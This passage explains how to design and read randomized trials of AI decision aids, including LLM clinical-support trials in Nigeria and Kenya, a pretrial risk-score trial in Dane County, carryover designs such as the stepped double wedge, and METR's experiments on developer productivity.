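An experiment in Nigeria gives some reason to doubt ratings of notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient and then revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined the same patient and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate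 for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference well within chance.

Academic physicians who had not met the patients reviewed the notes for 59 of them and found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. For the same patients, the physicians on site found errors only 4 points less often, a difference that could have been chance. The revised plans included fewer laboratory tests for malaria that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they detected no more cases. The health workers said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

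The academics may have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics had more training and perhaps a better sense of the long-term risks. The patients' outcomes can't show who was right, because the physicians on site treated everyone themselves. But a trial that used only the academics' ratings, or only the health workers' opinions, would have looked like a clear success.

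The second AI Consult study measured patients' outcomes. PATH, the non-profit organisation that sponsored the trial, announced its main aim in a summary titled *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a month before enrolment began. The trial would test whether fewer patients returned with unresolved problems or needed emergency care. Patients would receive follow-up calls on days 3 and 14.

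*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results of a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled about 9,700 patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Callers who did not know which clinicians had the tool collected this information, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

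The notes were again better with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel approved of the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant. Journalists and readers can take opposite impressions from the same trial, depending on which figures they see. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a non-significant 23% decrease in failures, which is the adjusted figure. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world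 primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

A tool that reduces failures at every clinic can still look harmful when the clinics' results are pooled, if more of the patients who get it are at clinics with sicker patients. In a hypothetical example, treatment without the tool fails for 1% of patients at clinic A and 3% at clinic B, where patients are sicker. The tool cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 2.4%. The group with the tool has 1,000 patients at A and 3,000 at B, so it has 8 + 72 = 80 failures, or 2.0%. The control group has 3,000 patients at A and 1,000 at B, so it has 30 + 30 = 60 failures, or 1.5%.

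The real trial was uneven in this way. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it. That imbalance could explain the reversal. The adjusted estimate is better, although it depends on the statistical model.

### How many people the trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

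$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates expected without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.015 \times 0.985)}{0.005^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

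The difference is squared in the denominator, so a trial looking for half the effect needs roughly four times as many people.

This formula assumes that every patient provides independent information. In the AI Consult trial, the lottery assigned clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results because they share that clinician's habits and skill. To correct for this, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

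$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \rho$$

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two patients who see the same clinician. The trial had about 94 patients per clinician. If ρ is 0.01, a value assumed here for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93. The trial then needs about 20,800 patients in each group, nearly twice as many as if ρ were 0.

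Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1% and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. The table gives the number of patients needed in each group under both sets of assumptions.

| Fall in treatment failure | If patients were independent | Design effect of 1.5 | Design effect of 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
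| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 20,800 |

The planners set a target of 9,000 patients in total. Even if 10% dropped out, that was well above the number the formula gives for detecting a halving. The trial ended up with about 4,700 patients in each group, which was enough to detect a halving but less than a quarter of the 20,800 per group needed to detect the smaller improvement.

Keeping the trial open for longer would not have solved the problem. When ρ is 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician provides only as much information as 100 independent patients (1/ρ). With about 51 clinicians in each group, the trial could reach the equivalent of at most 5,100 independent patients per group, and it needs 10,800. At 94 patients per clinician, the trial would need about 440 clinicians in total, roughly four times the number it had. A different design or analysis could reduce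 the number of clinicians needed, for example by using each clinician's results from before the trial.

### What the Kenyan result leaves open

The tool may not reduce treatment failure. The University of Birmingham quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that better clinical reasoning might change little because many people who visit primary care have conditions that get better by themselves.

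The trial may also have missed a real benefit. Its adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per thousand patients (95% interval from 13 fewer to 1 more), which matches the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% in the calculation above. With the trial's own design effect, a study of this size would have only about a one in three chance of detecting such a fall. Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute the limited precision to a lower failure rate than they expected, but they had planned for 2% in the control group and got 2.0%. The bigger problem was that they had planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve failures.

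Fourteen days may have been too short to show a benefit. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later. But a delayed benefit should start with more diagnoses or more treatment, and the trial found no sign of either. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults analyzed, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it, a difference that chance could explain.

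Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow the rest. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The control group's care may also have been unusually good. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, and Korom and colleagues say an earlier system of automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The first study had ended only four days before the trial began. If some of its AI users were in the new control group, they may have kept good habits from it, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

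The small number of failures is probably the most important of these explanations, because it would apply even if the others were false. The result is weak evidence for a modest benefit and fairly strong evidence against a very large one, but it does not show that the tool has no effect.

The safety result has similar limits. The reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool. When a harm occurs in none of n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 4,693 patients, that is about 6 in 10,000, even if the reviewers were right about every case. The trial also had no non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss researchers decide in advance to tolerate.

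Counting only deaths and hospital admissions would have made the outcome more serious but required a far larger trial. These events occurred in about 0.4% of the control group, and detecting a fall to 0.3% would require about 55,000 patients in each group before any correction for clustering. NPR quotes Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people. NPR applies this figure to treatment failures, but it seems to fit deaths and admissions, which are rarer, better.

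The employment service has an easier task in some ways, because finding a job is a common outcome and the service can assign job seekers individually, so it does not need the correction for clustering. To detect a rise from 39% to 42%, it needs about 4,200 people in each group. With 3,000 in each group, it had about a two-in-three chance. Detecting a rise of 0.4 percentage points would take about 234,000 people in each group.

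The service should calculate the size of the trial from the smallest improvement that would justify paying for the assistant, even if it hopes for a larger one. If that smallest improvement is 1 percentage point, the trial needs about 37,500 people in each group. If the service cannot find that many, it could run the trial jointly with other employment services, or accept before it starts that the result may not be clear enough to decide whether to keep the assistant.

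## Deciding who gets suggestions, and when

So far, the employment service has held a single lottery that gives each job seeker suggestions either throughout the trial or never. It could instead hold a lottery for every decision, for every job centre, or for the date each person's suggestions begin. The choice matters because someone who has used the assistant for two months may search differently even in a week when it is off. Statisticians call this effect of earlier suggestions on later decisions carryover. Some trial designs measure it, while others mix it into the result.

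### Four effects of one tool

Suppose the service counts how many interviews its users get per 1,000 applications (all numbers here are invented). In the tenth week, users who have never had suggestions get 60. Users who see suggestions for the first time that week get 68, and users who have had them every week get 65. Users who had them every week for the first nine weeks but not in the tenth get 55.

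Wang and Baiocchi define four effects from comparisons like these:

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always assisted, against never assisted | 65 − 60 = +5 |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time now, against never assisted | 68 − 60 = +8 |
| Habituation | Always assisted, against assisted for the first time now | 65 − 68 = −3 |
| Skilling | Assisted until now and then not, against never assisted | 55 − 60 = −5 |

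The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (8 − 3 = 5). The skilling effect must be measured separately, because only its comparison includes people who work without the assistant after getting used to it. A negative skilling effect means deskilling.

Users cannot easily see these effects for themselves. Somebody who loses the assistant in week ten drops from 65 to 55 interviews per 1,000 applications and may conclude that the assistant added 10. It added only 5, because this person would have got 60 without help if they had never used it.

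The signs of the first three effects can combine in six ways:

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | The tool helps at once, and helps more with use |
| + | − | + | The tool helps at once, and helps less with use |
| + | − | − | The tool helps new users but harms regular users |
| − | + | + | The tool harms new users but helps regular users |
| − | + | − | The tool harms at once, and harms less with use |
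| − | − | − | The tool harms at once, and harms more with use |

Anyone who plans to use a tool for years but judges it by a one-week trial would wrongly approve the tool in the third row and wrongly reject the tool in the fourth. If a tool harms only new users, Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving people realistic training before they use the tool for actual decisions, or simplifying its interface.

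The invented assistant belongs in the second row. Its benefit may fade because users come to accept whatever it suggests, or because they tire of it and stop reading. Both problems show the same signs but need nearly opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which is happening. The website's logs should help too, since users who rely on the assistant too much will accept more of its bad suggestions, while users who have tired of it will accept fewer of its good ones.

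The four effects also help explain why a benefit changes over time. Suppose the global effect was +10 in week one, when nobody had any history with the assistant, and is +5 in week ten. If the immediate effect in week ten is +8, the benefit would have fallen by 2 points even for a newcomer, perhaps because employers are hiring less. The other 3 points of the decline come from habituation, and retraining users could recover only those.

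### Assigning each decision separately

The service could toss a coin for each user every week to decide whether to show the ten suggested vacancies. Each user would then have some weeks with suggestions and some without, so differences between users would largely cancel out, and a trial with few users could still be precise. Of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 52 assigned suggestions separately for each decision, and half of those had fewer than 28 decision-makers.

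The trouble is that nobody in such a trial is always assisted or never assisted. By week ten, a typical user has had suggestions in about half of the earlier weeks. If both carryover effects grow in proportion to past exposure, each has reached half its full size:

$$\text{assisted weeks: } 68 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 66.5 \qquad \text{unassisted weeks: } 60 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 = 57.5$$

The trial's estimated benefit is 9, but the true global effect is 5. Of the 4 extra points, 1.5 arise because users in the trial are less habituated than they would be if they always had the assistant. The other 2.5 arise because the assistant has made the same users worse at searching in the comparison weeks.

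In general, if *p* is the share of decisions with suggestions, then

$$\text{reported effect} = \text{immediate} + p \times (\text{habituation} - \text{skilling})$$

$$\text{bias} = -(1-p) \times \text{habituation} - p \times \text{skilling}$$

Changing *p* does not solve the problem here. The reported effect is 8 + 2*p*, which is close to 8 if suggestions are rare, close to 10 if they are nearly constant, and never 5. Recruiting more users would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5.

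Assignment by decision can therefore make a harmful tool look useful, because the more the tool damages users' unassisted work, the larger the measured benefit. Suppose the four scores were 60, 63, 58 and 50 instead. Users who always have the tool would score 58, which is 2 points lower than users who never have it. But if half of past decisions were assisted, the trial's average scores would be 60.5 with the tool and 55 without it, an apparent benefit of 5.5 points.

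If a tool teaches its users, the trial instead underestimates its effect, because in unassisted weeks users still apply what they have learned. With scores of 60, 62, 70 and 68, the global effect is +10, but the trial's estimate is +2, the difference between 66 and 64.

Wang and Baiocchi work out the bias for three simple models of behaviour, each with a skilling effect of zero. Users defer to the tool more over time in the first, trust it less each time they see it make a mistake in the second, and learn to tell when it is right in the third. If the tool is right more than half the time, assignment by decision understates the tool's global effect when users become more deferential or more discerning, and overstates it when they lose trust.

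The overstatement in the lost-trust model is largest for a tool that is right 75% of the time. A more accurate tool gives users fewer mistakes to react to, and users lose less by ignoring a less accurate one.

These models and the formula above assume that carryover builds up in a simple way. The bias would be different if a user learned everything from the first suggestion, or nothing until the fiftieth.

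### Pretrial release in Dane County

The best-studied real trial of this kind took place in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. Court commissioners hold these hearings, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, but the research papers call them judges. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

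In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation for even-numbered cases, and decided odd-numbered cases without them. Prosecutors could not see the next number in advance, so they could not steer a case into either group.

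In the first 12 months, the trial covered 1,891 people, counting only the first case for anyone arrested more than once. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout (74.8%) and 705 of 948 with it (74.4%). About 28% of the people in the group without the printout and 27% in the group with it later committed a new crime.

The printout did change some decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The extra agreement came from setting bail in some cases and not setting it in others, so the overall bail rate hardly changed.

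#### Comparing the judge with and without the algorithm

To tell whether the decisions improved, researchers need to know how often the judge was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a mistake if the person then offends, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have offended on a signature bond. Researchers can't observe the second kind of mistake, because they never see what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

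Because of the lottery, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge correctly gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, the judge must be requiring unnecessary bail from fewer of them. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing the total number of mistakes in either.

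The counts Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works. The share of cases in which the judge gave a signature bond and the person then committed no new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary bail was 0.7 percentage points lower. Signature bonds for people who then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Adding the two differences gives an error rate a little under 2 points lower with the printout.

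A simple 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues use slightly updated data and adjust for the details of each case. They also find no significant improvement in missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

#### Estimating how the algorithm would do alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm alone decided cases, but court staff calculated its recommendation in every case, so researchers know what it would have decided. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree.

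In 195 of the 943 cases without the printout, the algorithm recommended bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so researchers can see whether those people offended. In another 89 cases, the judge required bail but the algorithm recommended a signature bond, and researchers don't know whether those people would have offended on one. They can do the calculation twice, assuming first that all 89 would have offended and then that none would have. This gives a range, which Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow using the cases with the printout.

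The range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have required more unnecessary bail than the judge did. For new violent crimes, it would also have made more mistakes overall. Replacing the algorithm with Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, gave much the same results.

These results do not show that judges are better than algorithms in general. The judge had read a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. Llama 3 received only the inputs to the risk scores.

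The printout's small effect is in line with other research. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews studies of algorithms in criminal courts and concludes that the algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

#### Did seeing the scores change the other decisions?

In this trial, "the judge alone" means a judge who sees the scores in about half of all cases. If the judge learned from the printouts to weigh a criminal record as the algorithm does, the judge would probably do the same in the odd-numbered cases, which come without scores. Decisions in the two groups would then look alike even if the algorithm had changed how the judge decided every case.

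Imai and colleagues tested for carryover, meaning whether the judge decided differently after a hearing date on which more of the cases had come with a printout. The 1,891 cases fell on 274 dates, about seven to a date. The researchers reassigned the printouts for the earlier dates at random many times by computer. In 71% of the random versions, the relationship was at least as strong as the real one (*p* = 0.71), so they found no evidence of carryover.

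But the test could have missed a large carryover effect. In simulations by Imai and colleagues, it had an 80% chance of detecting carryover only if the odds of a harsher decision were 2.7 times as high after a date when every case had a printout as after a date when none did. For example, if the judge required bail in 25% of cases after a date without printouts, the judge would have to require it in about 48% after a date when every case had one. Imai and colleagues also advise caution about the result.

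The test also looked back only one hearing date. A judge who learned slowly over several months would have seen scores in about half of the cases throughout, so what the judge had learned would differ very little from one date to the next. Leaving out repeat arrests does not help, because it only prevents one person's earlier case from affecting their later one, and the judge learns from everyone's cases.

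Both papers use interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues), came out in January 2024. By then the county had been using the algorithm in every eligible case for four years. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that printouts for all eligible defendants in custody would begin on 3 January 2020.

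### Assigning users or whole sites

A service can avoid mixing assisted and unassisted decisions by keeping each user in one group. This is the most common method, used in 124 of the 274 trials in the review. By week ten, one group has always had suggestions and the other never has, so the trial compares 65 with 60 and measures the global effect correctly.

The service cannot learn from the same trial why the effect is +5. The comparison in week one gives the immediate effect, but by week ten no first-time users are left to compare with regular ones. The trial also doesn't measure unassisted performance unless the service switches the suggestions off at some point.

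Assigning suggestions by user takes more people than assigning them by decision, because decisions by the same user resemble each other. Suppose each user makes 20 decisions and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 20 decisions provide about as much information as 4 decisions by different people.

Another 65 trials in the review used a crossover, which reduces this drawback because everyone works both with and without the tool, in an order set by lottery. With carryover, the order matters a great deal. In the invented example, suppose half the users have suggestions for the first nine weeks and then lose them, while the others get them only from week ten. Just before the switch, users would score roughly 65 with suggestions and 60 without, a difference of 5. Just after it, they would score 68 with and 55 without, a difference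 of 13. The average difference is 9, the same wrong answer as before. Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body, but it is hard to say how long a gap users would need to regain a lost skill.

Even keeping users in separate groups doesn't help if the groups affect each other. Suppose 3,000 job seekers in a town have the assistant and 3,000 don't, and 1,170 in each group would find work without it. The assistant helps its users get 60 more jobs, but 30 of these would otherwise have gone to people in the control group. So 1,230 people with the assistant find work and 1,140 without it do, a gap of 90, or 3 percentage points, although only 30 more people in the town have jobs than would have without the assistant.

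Wang and Baiocchi describe similar problems in hospitals, where patients compete for intensive-care beds and clinicians influence one another's opinion of the tool. In such cases, the lottery may have to assign the tool to whole sites rather than to individuals. If it gives the assistant to every job seeker in some towns and to none in others, a job that one seeker takes from a neighbour no longer counts as a gain.

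Assigning people in groups requires a much larger trial. With 6,000 job seekers in 20 towns of 300 and a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of people in the same town, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.01 = 3.99, so the 6,000 people provide about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Only 11 of the 274 trials assigned groups of decision-makers together.

### Staggering the start dates

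In a stepped wedge trial, everyone begins without the tool, and each person or site starts using it at a randomly assigned time. Organisations like this design because everybody has the tool by the end. In any given week, the service can measure the immediate effect by comparing people who have just started with people who have not started yet, and the habituation effect by comparing people who started long ago with people who have just started. Because each comparison uses data from the same week, a change in the job market does not distort it, as it would if the service compared each person before and after their start date.

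*Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) develops designs for experiments in which an effect fades as people get used to the treatment, as when customers start ignoring repeated promotional mail. Staggered starts alone do not measure the skilling effect, because nobody stops receiving suggestions. They also leave no unassisted group once the last person has started.

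### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi add people who always have the tool, people who never have it, and people who lose it on staggered dates. They call the result a stepped double wedge. Their formula for the size of each arm, as statisticians call the groups in a trial, gives the following numbers for 6,000 users and five periods:

| Arm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Users |
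|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | 888 |
| Always | On | On | On | On | On | 747 |
| Start in period 2 | Off | On | On | On | On | 582 |
| Start in period 3 | Off | Off | On | On | On | 601 |
| Start in period 4 | Off | Off | Off | On | On | 635 |
| Start in period 5 | Off | Off | Off | Off | On | 725 |
| Stop in period 2 | On | Off | Off | Off | Off | 411 |
| Stop in period 3 | On | On | Off | Off | Off | 427 |
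| Stop in period 4 | On | On | On | Off | Off | 456 |
| Stop in period 5 | On | On | On | On | Off | 528 |

In period 5, four of the arms match the four kinds of user in the invented example. Comparing "always" with "never" gives the global effect. Comparing "start in period 5" with "never" gives the immediate effect, and comparing "always" with "start in period 5" gives the habituation effect. Comparing "stop in period 5" with "never" gives the skilling effect.

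Some arms can be counted together until their schedules differ. People who will stop getting suggestions in period 5 get them without a break through period 4, so they count with the "always" arm until they stop. People who have not started yet count with the "never" arm.

The formula chooses the arm sizes that minimize the worst-case total error across all four effects and every period after the first. The "never" arm is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. The "stop" arms are the smallest, and each serves as a comparison for only one effect.

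#### What the extra arms cost

In period 5, only the 747 people in the "always" arm and the 888 in the "never" arm, 27% of all participants, contribute to the estimate of the global effect. Suppose the standard deviation of users' scores is 50 and the estimated global effect is 5. A plain trial with 3,000 people in each group would give a 95% interval from 2.5 to 7.5. The double wedge would give an interval from 0.1 to 9.9 in period 5, and it would need about 3.7 times as many people to match the plain trial's precision.

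The estimate of the skilling effect would be even less precise, at −5 with an interval from −10.4 to 0.4. The service could narrow these intervals by averaging over several periods, but the average would then combine users with different amounts of experience. If only the global effect matters, the service should run the plain trial.

The double wedge avoids the bias of assignment by decision, but its estimates are noisier. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs to compare their total error, from bias and noise together, in estimating the global effect averaged over the whole trial. The table shows how many decision-makers the double wedge needed before its error was smaller.

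| How users change | Weak carryover (0.05) | Medium carryover (0.1) | Strong carryover (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They defer to the tool more | About 3,700 | About 830 | About 175 |
| They trust it less after mistakes | More than any number tested | More than any number tested | About 5,800 |
| They learn when it is right | About 1,250 | About 260 | Better at every number tested |

The figures in the headings show roughly how much a long history of suggestions changes a user's chance of agreeing with the tool, so 0.05 means 5 percentage points. The change is smaller in the second row, which counts only the tool's mistakes.

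The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. At that size, assignment by decision comes closer to the global effect in eight of the nine cases, despite its bias, which is a fair argument for using it in a small trial. But the simulations assume that the skilling effect is zero, and in the job-search assistant example, deskilling caused more than half of the bias. Assignment by decision also cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without strong assumptions about how people learn.

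Few trials have tried to measure any of this, and the review's count of 51 out of 274 could be off by several. An AI tool first classified the trials, and a person corrected 36 of its errors on this question but may have missed others. In 22 of the 36, the tool had overlooked an analysis of changing behaviour.

#### Where the double wedge does not fit

Wang and Baiocchi designed the double wedge for a tool that recommends one option for one decision and does not change during the trial. A chatbot writes long answers that depend on what the user asks, and it may adapt to that user over time. If it does, the measured habituation effect would mix changes in the user with changes in the tool. The job-search assistant already departs from the one-option design, since it suggests ten vacancies at once.

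The design also needs an outcome for each decision or period. Interviews per 1,000 applications would work, but having a job by week twelve would not, because it results from many weeks of searching. Job seekers also leave when they find work. If the assistant helps people find work, those still searching with it in week ten are the people it has not helped, so the lottery no longer makes them comparable with people still searching without it. The design would better suit a tool for the service's advisers, because they stay in their jobs and see new clients every week.

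Wang and Baiocchi also assume that future assignments do not affect present behaviour. For example, an adviser who knows that the suggestions will stop on Monday might spend Friday copying them down. The service can keep the stopping dates secret, but some people may refuse to give up the tool when told to, or to join a group that never gets it. The trial can measure carryover only while it runs, so five months of data do not show the effects of using the tool for years.

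If the service needs to estimate the four effects at only one point, it can use four arms instead of ten by treating the first nine weeks as one period and the tenth week as another. For 6,000 users, Wang and Baiocchi's formula gives about 1,869 people who never have suggestions, 1,526 who always have them, 1,526 who start in week ten, and 1,079 who stop in week ten.

Until week ten, this is almost the same as a plain trial, with 2,605 people who have suggestions and 3,395 who do not, and it estimates the global effect almost as precisely. In week ten, with the same standard deviation of 50, the interval for the skilling effect would run from −8.7 to −1.3, enough to detect the deskilling. The service would not learn how quickly users lost the skill or whether they would regain it.

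## When participants will not work without the tool

A trial can compare people with and without a tool only if some of them agree to work without it. Once the tool is part of daily work, the people who value it most may refuse to take part, or may take part and use it anyway. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into both problems in two experiments with software developers.

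### Slower with AI, and unaware of it

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. Developers earned $150 an hour.

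The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The raw gap was 34%, but the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, and the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points. They were better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers about AI's effect, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

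After the experiment, 69% of the developers went on using Cursor, perhaps because working with AI took less effort, as some of them said.

The slowdown is an outdated guide to current tools. It was measured in experts using early-2025 models on large projects they knew very well. The lesson about self-reports is probably less dated. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

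### The experiment that developers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, now paying them $50 an hour. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the new data an unreliable signal, so the results don't establish a swing from 19% slower to 18% faster. They thought that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the experiment was very weak evidence of how much.

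The main problem was that more developers declined to do half their work without AI, even though they would be paid and could choose the tasks. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

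An invented example shows what this does to the result. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60% of a developer's tasks and 50% of the time on the other 40%. Counting every task equally, the average saving is

$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 26\%$$

The trial will show a time saving of 10% if developers withhold all the tasks on which AI saves half the time, and 20% if they withhold half of those tasks. Both figures are correct for the tasks in the trial, but the confidence interval doesn't reflect the missing tasks.

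Developers who decline to take part change the mix of participants in the same way. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It also cut the pay at the same time, which probably made the problem worse, and it cannot separate the two effects.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true benefit, because the missing people and tasks are those that AI helps most. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers know where AI helps them, and in early 2025 they did not even know whether it helped. If they mostly withheld tedious tasks, including them might hardly change the average. A trial that collects developers' forecasts of the time saved can partly check this assumption. If AI saved more time on the submitted tasks where developers expected a large saving, the withheld tasks would probably have raised the average.

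### Abandoned tasks and uncountable hours

If participants withhold a task before the coin toss, the comparison among the remaining tasks is at least fair, but if they abandon it afterwards, the comparison is unfair because the two groups then contain different kinds of task.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, and that AI cuts every task by 20%. The averages should be 6 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. Now suppose that developers give up on half of the 10-hour tasks that the coin flip assigns to be done without AI. The average for the tasks they finish without AI drops to 4.7 hours, so AI appears to slow them down slightly even though it saves a fifth of the time on every task. Adjusting for forecast length, as METR did in early 2025, would correct the bias in this example, but not if developers abandoned the tasks that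 turned out harder than they had forecast.

In the early 2025 experiment, developers left only 7 tasks unfinished without AI and 6 with it, and the slowdown was similar when developers with unfinished tasks were excluded. In the later experiment, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it.

Time also became harder to measure. Many developers now use agents, AI programs that work on a task by themselves, and do something else in the meantime. Say a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, leaves it to run for 40 minutes and spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of attention. If it would have taken 45 minutes by hand, using the agent took a third longer by the clock but less than half the attention. Developers running several agents at once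 found it difficult to say how long they had spent on anything. Researchers need to choose one measure before the trial, and attention is usually the better choice for studying how much work one person can do.

### When people ignore their assignment

Some people join the trial and then do not follow their random assignment. In METR's labelled screen recordings from early 2025, developers prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the recordings where AI was allowed, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 where it was not.

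Suppose 70% of the group with suggestions in the employment service's trial use the assistant, and 10% of the control group use it through someone else's account. The service should still count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, which gives the same 3-percentage-point difference as before. Statisticians call this analysis by assignment, or intention to treat.

The service can then estimate the effect of actually using the assistant by dividing the job seekers into three types:

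| Type of job seeker | With suggestions on offer | In the control group | Number per 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds a way to use it | Uses it | Uses it | 300 |
| Uses it only if the lottery offers it | Uses it | Does not use it | 1,800 |
| Never uses it | Does not use it | Does not use it | 900 |

The lottery changes what only 1,800 of them do. The group with suggestions had 90 more people in work than the control group, so all 90 must come from these 1,800, which is 5 in every hundred. In general,

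$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in outcome}}{\text{difference in use}} = \frac{3}{0.70 - 0.10} = 5 \text{ points}$$

The confidence interval stretches too, from 0.5–5.5 points to roughly 0.8–9.2.

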